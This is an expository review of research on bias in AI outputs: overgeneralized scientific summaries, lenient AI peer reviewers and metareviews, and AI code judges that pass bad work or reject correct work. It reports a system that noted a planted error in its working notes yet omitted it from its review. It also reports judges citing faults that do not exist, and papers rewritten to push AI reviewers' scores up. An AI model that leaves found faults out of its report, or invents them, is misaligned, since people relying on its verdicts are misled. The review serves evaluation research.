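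### Research findings that become too broad

A summary can mislead without sounding more positive than its source. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether AI summaries keep the limits that scientists place on their conclusions. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles.

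They looked for three kinds of change. A model could drop the reference to the people studied, so that a finding about certain patients became a claim about patients in general. It could change the past tense to the present, so that a trial result read as a general fact. Or it could turn a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that a procedure on the veins of patients with severely blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

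On 100 medical abstracts, the share of texts with at least one of these broad conclusions was as follows:

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Three of these four models did worse when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee also report that 89% of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries contained a broad conclusion, compared with 20% of the abstracts, a 39-fold difference in odds. Across all the abstracts, summaries from the three Claude models they tested did not differ significantly from the originals.

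Unlike the San Diego team, Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries with human ones, which experts had written about 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high as in the experts' summaries. University press officers might have drawn broad conclusions more often than these experts, since they have more reason to exaggerate.

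How much these overgeneralizations matter may depend on how serious a change of tense is. For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee counted exactly as many overgeneralizing summaries as summaries that moved from past to present tense, whatever the prompt. Writing "the drug lowers blood pressure" instead of "the drug lowered blood pressure" extends the claim beyond the trial, but it is also an ordinary way to describe research, and some of these broader claims may well be true. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence supported them.

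Overgeneralizing differs from positivity bias because it can exaggerate bad news as easily as good. One abstract in the study reported that exposure to disinformation had harmed participants' beliefs about climate change. ChatGPT-4 turned this into a claim about people's beliefs in general, which makes disinformation sound more harmful. Another abstract reported that caffeinated coffee had not led to significantly more of one type of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 turned this into a general statement about coffee, which makes coffee sound safer.

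The two errors are still related, because scientists publish successes more often than failures. If most published trials of treatments report benefits, a model that exaggerates positive and negative results equally will still make treatments look better on average. The two errors can also occur together. In one trial, patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots than those who took another drug, enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as evidence that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin. The summary omits the limits of the trial and presents a risk of aspirin as an advantage of enoxaparin.

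Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference training is partly responsible for overgeneralization, because raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to careful ones. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models. One model is weak evidence, particularly since the Claude models, which were finished products, did at least as well.

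### Rewritten arguments

If models had a general preference for positive language, it should also appear when they rewrite a text without having to shorten it. Huber and Niklaus asked models to improve student essays and other short arguments, and concluded that there was no positivity bias. In their closest analysis, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 made 335 texts clearly more negative and 211 clearly more positive, and left 203 about the same. The average tone, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11.

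Huber and Niklaus also calculated each text's change as a percentage of its original score. The average change was an increase of 629%, but the median was a fall of 15%. The average is so high because some of the originals scored almost exactly zero, so even a tiny change in wording produced a very large percentage change.

The originals were mildly positive on average, and rewriting moved them towards neutral, as summarising did with many of the Amazon reviews. A neutral tone can be too favourable when the subject is grave. Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, found that the restrained tone of AI-assisted articles can leave relevant voices underrepresented, most noticeably in reporting on human rights. Such an article could show no excess of positive language when tested and still make an abuse sound less serious than its victims would.

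## Whether AI peer reviewers are lenient or unable to tell good papers from bad

AI reviewers tend to give scientific papers higher scores than human reviewers do. If an AI reviewer ranks papers sensibly but scores them all too high, a conference could correct the scores by subtracting a point or two. That correction doesn't help when a reviewer gives nearly every paper the same high score, as several older or openly available models do. Stronger models can tell good papers from bad, though less finely than people can, and their leniency varies with the model and its instructions.

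Nearly all the evidence comes from machine-learning conferences, especially the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Three or four people usually review each paper and score it on a scale up to 10, where 6 means just good enough to accept. The authors then reply, and an area chair writes a metareview that recommends a decision.

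### Reviews written with AI help

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied reviews from ICLR 2024, the first ICLR whose reviewers could use ChatGPT. They ran all 28,028 reviews through GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, and used its false alarms on reviews from earlier years to correct their estimate. At least 15.8% of the reviews had AI help, and these scored papers 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same papers.

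To find out whether this affected decisions, they paired papers on similar topics that had identical scores from all but one reviewer. In each pair, the remaining review was AI-assisted for one paper and human for the other. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

Sharma and colleagues extended this work to more than 125,000 pairs of a paper and a review, from ICLR and two other large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They wanted to know whether AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers, which would be a form of self-preference. Their detector relies on the fact that language models use some words much more often than people do. It treats the words of a text as a mixture:

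(1 − α) × human word frequencies + α × AI word frequencies

The detector finds the value of α that makes the text's actual words most probable. Sharma and colleagues counted a text as AI-assisted if α was above 0.15. By that measure, 26.65% of reviews and 3.31% of papers were AI-assisted at the latest ICLR in their data. The method can't show what a reviewer used the AI for, such as whether they wrote harsh notes and had ChatGPT tidy the English or asked ChatGPT for a verdict.

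They then fitted a regression to the scores from ICLR 2024 and 2025:

score = baseline + a × (AI-assisted paper) + b × (AI-assisted review) + c × (both) + research area

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. An AI-assisted review therefore adds b to the score of a human-written paper and b + c to the score of an AI-assisted one. The estimates were 0.25 and 0.63 points, so AI-assisted reviews seemed to raise the scores of AI-assisted papers by 0.38 points more than those of human-written papers.

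However, the regression compares different papers, which may differ in ways that the research area doesn't capture. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared the average human and AI-assisted scores of each of 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The AI-assisted scores were 0.24 points higher than the human scores for human-written papers and 0.34 points higher for AI-assisted papers. The 0.1-point difference is only about a quarter of the apparent favour toward AI-assisted papers in the regression, and could plausibly be chance (p = 0.058).

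Differences in paper quality can account for the rest. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality and compared the other reviews. Where the set-aside score was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous than human ones. For better papers, the gap was close to zero. About 52% of the AI-assisted papers fell into this weakest group, compared with 28% of the human-written ones. If reviewers added 0.45 points to weak papers and nothing to the others, regardless of whether AI helped write them, AI-assisted papers would gain about 0.11 points more on average, which is almost exactly the difference that remained.

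This makes special favour unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Within each quality group, the same-paper comparison found no significant favour, but the strongest group contained only 29 AI-assisted papers. The regression still showed an extra half-point for AI-assisted papers of middling quality. In an experiment reported in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite papers without changing the science, and AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points. They gave the model the original AI review, though, so it could address the reviewer's specific complaints as well as polish the style.

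None of the comparisons of real reviews can separate the effect of AI from the kind of person who uses it. Reviewers in a hurry, for example, may be both more generous and more likely to use ChatGPT. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, addressed this with a randomised experiment at ICML 2026. One policy banned AI, and the other allowed reviewers to use it to understand papers and polish their text, but not to judge the work. Average scores under the two policies were 3.31 and 3.32, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%.

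In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway. But 91.5% of those under the permissive policy had used it, so the two groups still differed greatly in their AI use. The experiment is good evidence that help with reading and wording barely changes scores. The leniency in the earlier studies may have come from reviewers letting the AI judge the paper, or the reviewers who used AI may have been more lenient to begin with.

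### Reviews written entirely by AI

Scores rise much more when no human is involved in the review. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025, with no instruction to be lenient or harsh. It gave nearly all of them between 6 and 7. Its scores averaged 1.6 points above the human scores for human-written papers and 2.2 points above for AI-assisted ones. Among accepted papers, this difference between the two kinds again disappeared, and GPT-4o scored both about 0.7 points above the human scores.

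GPT-4o's scores show both rating compression and leniency. If GPT-4o had only squeezed its scores towards the average human score of about 5, it would have underrated accepted papers, but it overrated those too.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found an even narrower range. Alharbi had two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, score 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. Human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 for the clear rejections, 5.4 for the borderline papers and 6.8 for the clear acceptances. When the models had only the text, they gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Their scores rose when they also had the figures, with Qwen giving one group the highest score, 8.1.

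Part of this comparison is unfair to the models. ICLR's website keeps only the final version of accepted papers, which the authors have improved in response to the reviews. This version may deserve a higher score from a model than the human reviewers gave the original. For rejected papers, however, the public version is the one the reviewers saw, and the gap between model and human scores was largest for these papers.

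*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI scores for 50 ICLR 2026 submissions, collected before the revised versions appeared. Human reviewers gave these papers 4.3 on average. GPT-5 gave them 6.8, and two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, both gave them 7.9. GPT-5 was better than the open models at telling accepted papers from rejected ones. Human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones, and GPT-5 scored them 0.87 points higher. Qwen3-VL scored them only 0.09 points higher, and Llama 4 Scout scored the rejected papers very slightly higher. GPT-5's scores also correlated with the human averages (0.62), while the open models' scores had no significant correlation with them.

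More recent models can be much closer to people. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested three models on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. A third of the papers had been unsuccessful, a third had earned a poster at the conference, and a third had earned a talk, or "oral", which is reserved for the best. The papers in the three groups covered similar topics. The median scores were:

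| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini gave significantly higher scores than the human reviewers in every group, including an 8 for 16 of the rejected papers. GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly from the humans on rejected papers or posters, but gave orals lower scores. All three models distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones but, unlike the human reviewers, did not distinguish orals from posters. None of the models gave a 0 or a 10.

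The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude are hard to reconcile with a general positivity bias. They look more like mild compression, with scores that are about right for most papers and too low for the best. Some of the lost detail comes from the test itself, since each model gave one score per paper and could choose only even numbers, while the human scores were averages of several reviewers.

Results for similar models differ, even on papers from the same conference. Baumann and colleagues built AI reviewers on GPT-5.1 and a Claude model and tested them on 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The average scores were 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers. Both the model versions and the instructions were different, and instructions matter a great deal.

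### How much the instructions matter

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compares five AI reviewers with human ones on the same 120 ICLR papers. With a standard prompt, all five gave higher scores than the humans, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. With a strict prompt, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 gave lower scores than the humans, a Qwen model gave about the same scores, and only a Gemini model was still clearly lenient.

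The strict prompt lowered the Gemini model's average score from 7.7 to 6.5, but the rank correlation between its scores and human scores barely changed, going from 0.45 to 0.46. In signal detection terms, the prompt shifted the model's threshold but had little effect on its sensitivity, which is its ability to tell good papers from bad.

A strict prompt can even make scores less useful. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5-mini example papers for each possible score and asked it to be critical. The model gave half of their ICLR papers an 8 and spread the rest over 3, 5 and 6. When they told it to act as the most critical reviewer on a top committee, the average fell and only 7% of the papers received an 8, but 73% were tied at 6.

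Zhu and colleagues also found the pattern expected from compression. Across 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, GPT-5-mini gave an average score of 6.86, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. For ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5, the model's scores were almost 2.5 points higher than the humans' scores, while for those with a human average of 7.5, they were 0.34 points lower.

Their most striking result, that GPT-5-mini scored 479 of 500 rejected papers as acceptable, needs a correction. They counted any score of 5 or more as acceptable, but a 5 on the ICLR scale means slightly below the acceptance threshold. GPT-5-mini gave a 5 to about 15% of the ICLR papers, or roughly 150. Even if all of those were rejected papers, about 330 of the 500 must still have received a 6 or higher, which is very lenient but much less so than 479 would suggest.

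Leniency is therefore a lesser problem in AI reviewers than being unable to tell good papers from bad. A conference can correct for leniency by subtracting points or writing a stricter prompt, and it can stretch a narrow range of scores if the papers are in roughly the right order. These corrections might work for GPT-5 in Fichtl and colleagues' test, but they couldn't work for Llama or Qwen, because their scores contained almost no information about which papers were better.

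Baumann and colleagues found that the scores in real AI-written reviews were informative, but less so than human scores, across 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had received both kinds of review. When one accepted and one rejected paper are picked at random, the human scores favour the accepted one 82% of the time and the AI scores 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison gives the human scores some advantage because only 21% of all the conference's reviews were AI-written, so the human averages typically drew on more reviews and were less noisy. Area chairs may also have ignored reviews that were obviously AI-written.

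### Missed faults or a low bar

To test whether AI reviewers overlook faults, Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers. One edit changed a 2.25-fold speed-up in a paper's summary to 2.5-fold but left the correct number in the results. The two models caught 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to check the numbers and figures against each other. Adding the figures made the models catch fewer errors but raised their scores. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models hadn't received.

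These are poor results, but they don't show that AI reviewers miss more than people do, because Alharbi didn't test human reviewers. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a planted flaw. The two models Alharbi tested are also ageing, so they are a weak guide to current ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers and found that three leading models, given the same prompt, differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught.

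Some AI reviewers notice faults but leave them out of their reviews. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several AI review systems on 115 papers, each with one planted error. For most of the systems, the final reviews listed the error as a weakness in 15% to 27% of cases, and *ProReviewer*'s own system did best. The paper also found cases where this system recorded the error in its working notes but did not report it.

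GPT-5's reviews are stronger evidence that leniency doesn't require missing the faults. When Fichtl and colleagues broke the reviews down into separate points, GPT-5 typically made 36 per review and human reviewers 11. GPT-5 therefore raised more of the weaknesses that humans had raised, and it did about as well as a human reviewer when the comparison allowed for the number of points. It also covered serious complaints better than minor ones. Yet it scored the papers 2.5 points higher. GPT-5 seems to have found as much wrong with the papers as a person would, and counted it less heavily. This fits a lenient threshold better than weak fault-finding, at least for this model. (Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, matched up the complaints, so the comparison depends on its judgment.)

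The wording of the reviews may suggest that the models are too kind. Fichtl and colleagues searched for phrases such as "highly recommend", "suitable for publication" and "significant contribution", and found at least one in 47 of Llama's 50 reviews, 21 of Qwen's, 16 of GPT-5's and 44 of the 192 human reviews.

But the AI reviews were far longer, so they had many more chances to use one of these gushing phrases. GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words and the human ones 454. If 23% of human reviews contain such a phrase, a set of human reviews totaling 3,447 words would contain at least one about 86% of the time, but only 32% of GPT-5's reviews did. The same rough calculation gives 77% for Qwen and 66% for Llama, whose actual rates were 42% and 94%. Allowing for length, only Llama gushed more than people do. Qwen gave scores just as high as Llama's with much less gushing, so the tone of a review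 is a poor guide to how lenient its score is.

### Metareviews

Area chairs use AI even more than reviewers do. Sharma and colleagues detected AI use in about 49% of the metareviews for ICLR 2025. Among papers in the same research area with similar reviewer scores and similar levels of disagreement between reviewers, those with AI-assisted metareviews had 24% higher odds of acceptance.

Lenience on the AI's part doesn't seem to explain the link between AI use and acceptance, because GPT-4o was much harsher than the area chairs. When Sharma and colleagues gave it the reviews of 230 papers and asked for a decision, it accepted 44 of them (19.1%). The area chairs had accepted 107 (46.5%), including all 44 of those, so they were clearly not just copying the AI's decisions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use AI more often for acceptances, which mostly require a summary of what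 the reviewers liked, and write rejections themselves because those need more careful arguments. More lenient area chairs may also be more likely to use AI.

The same model was therefore lenient as a reviewer and harsh as a metareviewer. Sharma and colleagues think GPT-4o may take the labels on the scale too literally. ICLR labels an 8 "accept", but reviewers reserve it for very good papers. Taking the labels literally might lead the model to give high scores too freely as a reviewer and to judge papers with middling scores too harshly as a metareviewer. Another possible reason is that a reviewer has to find a paper's faults, while a metareviewer receives a list of them from human reviewers. Either way, a fixed positivity bias should have made the model generous in both roles.

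### Whether human scores are a fair yardstick

Human reviewers disagree so much that their scores are a shaky standard. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimated how closely two first-round reviews of the same ICLR paper agree. The correlation fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.20 in 2026 and 0.19 in 2027, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none at all. Averaging several reviews helps. If r is the correlation between two reviews, the correlation between the averages of two separate panels of k reviewers is

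k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For four reviewers and the 2026 value of r, this comes to 0.5. So if a paper's average score is two points above the conference average, we would expect a new panel to score it only one point above.

As with the essays discussed earlier, this matters when a study sorts work by human scores and then judges the models against those same scores. Alharbi's clear rejections averaged 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. If the typical paper scored about 4.3, as in the samples of Baumann and Fichtl and their colleagues, new human panels would probably give these groups roughly 3.9 and 5.6. The gap would shrink from 3.4 points to about 1.7, so about half of the contrast between the models' scores and the human scores was luck. Alharbi's models still do badly by this standard, since their averages for text alone differed by at most 0.2 points and were all far too high.

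The same effect weakens the evidence that newer models are harsh towards orals. Those papers became orals partly because their reviewers happened to like them, so a fair new reviewer would probably score them lower too. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting papers with a separate human review.

Even a large panel can share a bias. Arbuzov and colleagues found that scores of 8 fell from 12.0% of ICLR ratings in 2023 to 7.8% in 2025. They couldn't tell whether standout papers had become rarer or reviewers more reluctant to give an 8. If reviewers have become stricter, an AI that kept to the old standard would now seem lenient.

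Experts also disagree most about how much a fault matters, which seems to be what separates AI scores from human ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual criticisms from reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Pairs of scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 59.9% on whether it was significant. So when GPT-5 lists the same weaknesses as a human reviewer but gives a higher score, it isn't obvious that the human weighed them correctly.

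A conference's acceptance rate provides a separate check on leniency. ICLR accepted about 32% of reviewed papers in 2024 and 2025, and its scale defines a 6 as just above the bar for acceptance. A reviewer that gives nearly every paper a 6 or more is therefore too lenient for the conference's purposes, however good the papers are. Neither the scores nor the acceptance rate measures whether those papers are good science.

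## Whether AI judges and graders miss faults or invent them

AI judges both accept bad code and reject good code, and these verdicts are easier to check than their reviews of papers. In one large study, most judges accepted at least three-quarters of the bad code. In another study, some rejected more than four-fifths of the good code. The studies used different tasks, instructions and kinds of fault, which may explain much of the difference.

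### Judges that accept bad feedback

Jain and colleagues had 14 language models write comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, to help the students fix their mistakes. The same models then judged each comment as valid or invalid. Human experts also labelled the comments from six of the models. The experts counted a comment as invalid if it gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. A comment that was merely unnecessary still counted as valid.

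Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments (the true positive rate) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones (the true negative rate). They also tended to miss the same faults. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges, and only 2% were rejected by all 14.

The judges' overall accuracy barely reflected this, because only 453 of the 5,973 labelled comments (7.6%) were invalid. On this set, a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 92% for one that accepts every comment.

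The judges' leniency is also partly justified because bad comments are rare. If more than nine in ten comments are valid, a judge will be right most often by accepting the doubtful ones. The prompt didn't tell the models how common invalid comments were, but their judgments may still have reflected an expectation that comments are good. Accepting doubtful comments is the wrong policy when a missed fault does more harm than a false alarm, as it may for a student who follows the wrong advice.

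Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any model. Its sensitivity, by the formula given earlier, is 1.07, about the same as the 1.08 of a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones. Gemini was therefore stricter but no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones. With a neutral threshold, either judge would classify about 70% of each kind correctly. That would be much better than rejecting only 25% of the invalid comments, but three in ten would still be accepted, so leniency explains only part of why the judges miss faults.

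### Letting the judges vote

Combining the judges reduced the largest error only slightly. Jain and colleagues estimated what share of each model's comments were valid and compared the estimates with the human labels. The worst single judge was too harsh on Qwen Coder Plus, putting its share of valid comments at 75.2% when the true figure was 92.8%, an error of 17.6 percentage points. With a majority vote of the 14 judges, the largest error was 14.8 points.

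Much of that error came from missing verdicts rather than leniency. In 9.7% of cases a judge failed to return a usable verdict, often because it garbled the required format, and the vote counted a missing verdict as one against the comment. When Jain and colleagues repaired the formatting, the share of missing verdicts fell to 3.5% and the largest error fell to 4.8 points. The majority still rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because voting cancels only errors that differ between judges and these judges shared too many of theirs.

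A "minority veto", under which a comment fails if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid, worked better. It reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, but Jain and colleagues used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, which makes the result look better than it should.

The veto estimates the share of valid comments much better than it catches invalid ones. It accepted 95.5% of the valid comments and rejected 30.9% of the invalid ones. Among 1,000 comments of which 75 are invalid, it would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly accept about 52. These errors nearly cancel, so it would overestimate the number of valid comments by only ten. That is good enough for a company comparing two models, but students would still receive the 52 invalid comments. The cancellation depends on invalid comments being rare. If half the comments were invalid, the veto would accept 82% of all comments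 when only 50% were valid.

### Correcting the pass rate

If a judge's error rates are known, one can work backwards from the share of work it passes to the share that is really good. Call the true share g and the share that the judge passes P. The judge passes some good work correctly and some bad work by mistake, so

P = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Collecting the terms that contain g gives

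P = (1 − TNR) + g × (TPR + TNR − 1)

and solving for g gives

g = (P − (1 − TNR)) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose half of the work is good and the judge has a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25. It passes 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.855, or 85.5% of the work. Putting that figure into the last formula gives (0.855 − 0.75) ÷ 0.21 = 0.5, the true share of good work.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in P by almost five. If the judge checks 1,000 items, the 85.5% has a margin of error of about 2 points either way from chance alone. The correction widens that margin to about 10 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A person who labelled about 90 items would get an equally precise answer.

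That calculation assumes the two rates are known exactly. If the judge's true negative rate were really 0.20, it would pass 88% of the work, and someone who still used 0.25 would conclude that 62% was good. If the two rates add to 1, the judge is as likely to pass bad work as good work, so the formula divides by zero and no correction can help.

Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method. Each of 14 judges assessed comments from each of 14 models, which gave 196 pass rates. They fitted a regression to these pass rates to estimate together the share of each model's comments that should have passed and each judge's true positive and true negative rates. The regression also penalized departures from the human labels where they existed, most heavily for the true negative rates.

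Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because the regression could not detect that the judges were lenient. With labels for one model's comments, it was about as accurate as the best vote. With labels for five models, it estimated the share for the sixth to within 1.2 points on average.

The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the six models' true shares ranged only from 86.5% to 95.4%. Ignoring the judges and guessing that the sixth model would match the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The method needs a test on models that differ more.

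It also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same whatever it is judging, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. They tested only one task, and a judge's error rates can change a lot even within a single task.

### Judges that reject working code

Jin and Chen found the opposite bias. They took programming problems from three standard collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired a correct solution to each with a buggy one. Five models then judged whether each solution met the written requirement, without running the code. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no. A longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked any model that answered no to explain the problem and fix the code.

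The results for HumanEval were:

| Model | Correct code rejected, yes or no only | Correct code rejected, longest prompt | Buggy code accepted, yes or no only | Buggy code accepted, longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
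| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

Even with the shortest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct solutions. On MBPP, they rejected between 34.7% and 74.7%. The longest prompt raised the rejection rate for all five models on all three collections. The rate rose most for GPT-4o, which rejected 35.9% of the correct MBPP solutions with the shortest prompt and 87.9% with the longest.

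Gemini's increase may be due to chance, though. When Jin and Chen later tested a remedy with the same long prompt, Gemini rejected 25.0% of the correct HumanEval solutions, slightly fewer than when asked for only a yes or no. Asking for an explanation without a fix also had mixed effects. It more than doubled GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval, to 58.5%, but lowered Mistral's to 31.1%.

The longest prompt seems to have changed most models' thresholds more than their ability to spot bugs. Gemini's sensitivity on HumanEval was 2.0 with both the shortest and the longest prompt. GPT-4o's true positive rate fell from 73.8% to 26.8%, so using the rate measured with one prompt to correct results from the other would have given a badly wrong answer.

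The judges justified their false rejections with faults that didn't exist. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for these rejections and found that nearly half claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In addition, 14.1% added a requirement that wasn't in the problem, 13.2% alleged a mistake at the edge of a range, and 11.7% misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

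Some correct rejections also rested on imaginary faults. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval solution, its explanation identified the right type of bug only 59.1% of the time, compared with 44.2% for Llama. A judge that rejects almost everything will have a high true negative rate whether or not it identifies the actual faults.

The explanations also didn't always match the verdicts. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for contradictions between the two. When GPT-4o's own verdict contradicted its explanation, it had nearly always rejected code that the explanation described as correct. When Gemini's did, it had mostly accepted code after describing a defect in it. Gemini could thus be lenient even after describing an apparent fault, as GPT-5 seemed to be when reviewing papers.

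Some of the false rejections may be reasonable. A short requirement can allow several interpretations, and Jin and Chen acknowledge that a judge will appear to be wrong if it follows a plausible interpretation that differs from the official solution's.

In their remedy, when a judge rejects some code and proposes a fix, a program runs both versions on a set of tests. If both pass and behave in the same way, the fix was unnecessary and the program overturns the rejection. On average across the five models, this cut false rejections on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, with a small rise in false acceptances. But the tests included HumanEval's own tests, which are part of what defines a correct solution, and someone who already has tests that good has much less need of an AI judge.

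### Marking students' diagrams

AI graders can also mark students more strictly than human graders do. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) compared six openly available models with teaching assistants on 92 exam answers from a first-year software course. The students had drawn class diagrams, which show the parts of a software system and how they are related. The marking scheme had 40 criteria, each worth up to one point for a required element, such as a "charging station" or the link between a station and its ports.

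Five of the six models gave lower marks than the assistants. Qwen3-80B was the harshest, marking below the assistants 5.6 times as often as above them. Its average shortfall was 0.087 points per criterion, or about 3.5 points on the 40-point exam. GLM 4.7, whose total marks correlated best with the assistants' (0.80), was about 1.8 points too low. Gemma3-27b was close to neutral overall but lenient on some of the hardest criteria.

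The marking scheme here rewarded what was present, so a grader that overlooked a correct element took a mark away from the student, whereas a judge that overlooks a bug makes the work look better than it is. The models disagreed with the assistants most about a part of the system that the exam question mentioned last and about chains of several linked parts, which is where one would expect a reader to lose track. An AI grader that misses things can therefore be harsh on one task and lenient on another without generally favouring high or low marks.

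The models also had less information than the assistants, who saw each diagram as a picture. The models received only a written description that a program had extracted from the student's file. The program couldn't reliably match students' free-text notes to the right relationship in the diagram, so the models may have marked some elements as missing because they were lost during extraction.

The assistants' marks may also be wrong, and *Beyond Grading Accuracy* doesn't treat them as the truth. It suggests that the models often applied the marking scheme more literally than the assistants did. An assistant who can see what a student meant may award a point that the scheme, read strictly, doesn't allow. The paper mentions adding 5% to the models' marks as a stopgap, but suggests it is better to have an assistant check them.

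### Judging their own work

AI judges have tended to be generous when grading writing tasks that have no checkable answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, took their task from the payments industry, where card networks group businesses into categories and estimate each category's risk of fraud and disputed payments. They asked five models to explain what makes a business low or high risk and to give examples, such as grocery stores and casinos. The five models and 26 industry experts then scored the explanations out of 10, with each model scoring its own as well as the others'.

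The AI scores were 0.46 points higher on average than the experts' scores, and they were higher in 23 of the 25 pairings of judge and author. But the models differed greatly in how they scored themselves:

| Model | Experts' score | Its own score | Gap from the experts | Gap from the other AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 8.80 | −0.01 | −0.33 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.88 | 9.08 | +0.20 | −0.31 |
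| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 9.34 | +1.14 | +0.77 |
| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 9.08 | +1.03 | +0.71 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 8.52 | +0.79 | +0.21 |

GPT-5.1 seemed self-critical compared with the other AI judges, but its score for itself almost exactly matched the experts' score, and the other judges had been too generous. Comparing the judges only with each other can't reveal a bias they all share, because their gaps from the peer average always cancel out. The comparison with the human panel showed that the AI judges were lenient as a group.

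Self-preference explains only a small part of this leniency. On average, the models scored their own explanations 0.63 points higher than the experts did. The overall average of 0.46 implies that they scored one another's about 0.42 points higher. Hiding the authors' names shrank the gaps between the models' scores for themselves and their peers' scores by about a quarter on average, but reversed none of them.

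The result for GPT-5.1 is also less clear than it looks, because the two models that scored themselves most accurately had also written the explanations that the experts liked best. A judge that gave everything about a 9 would seem to score itself accurately or too low if it wrote well, and too high if it wrote badly. With only one set of explanations from each model, the experiment can't separate good self-assessment from good writing.

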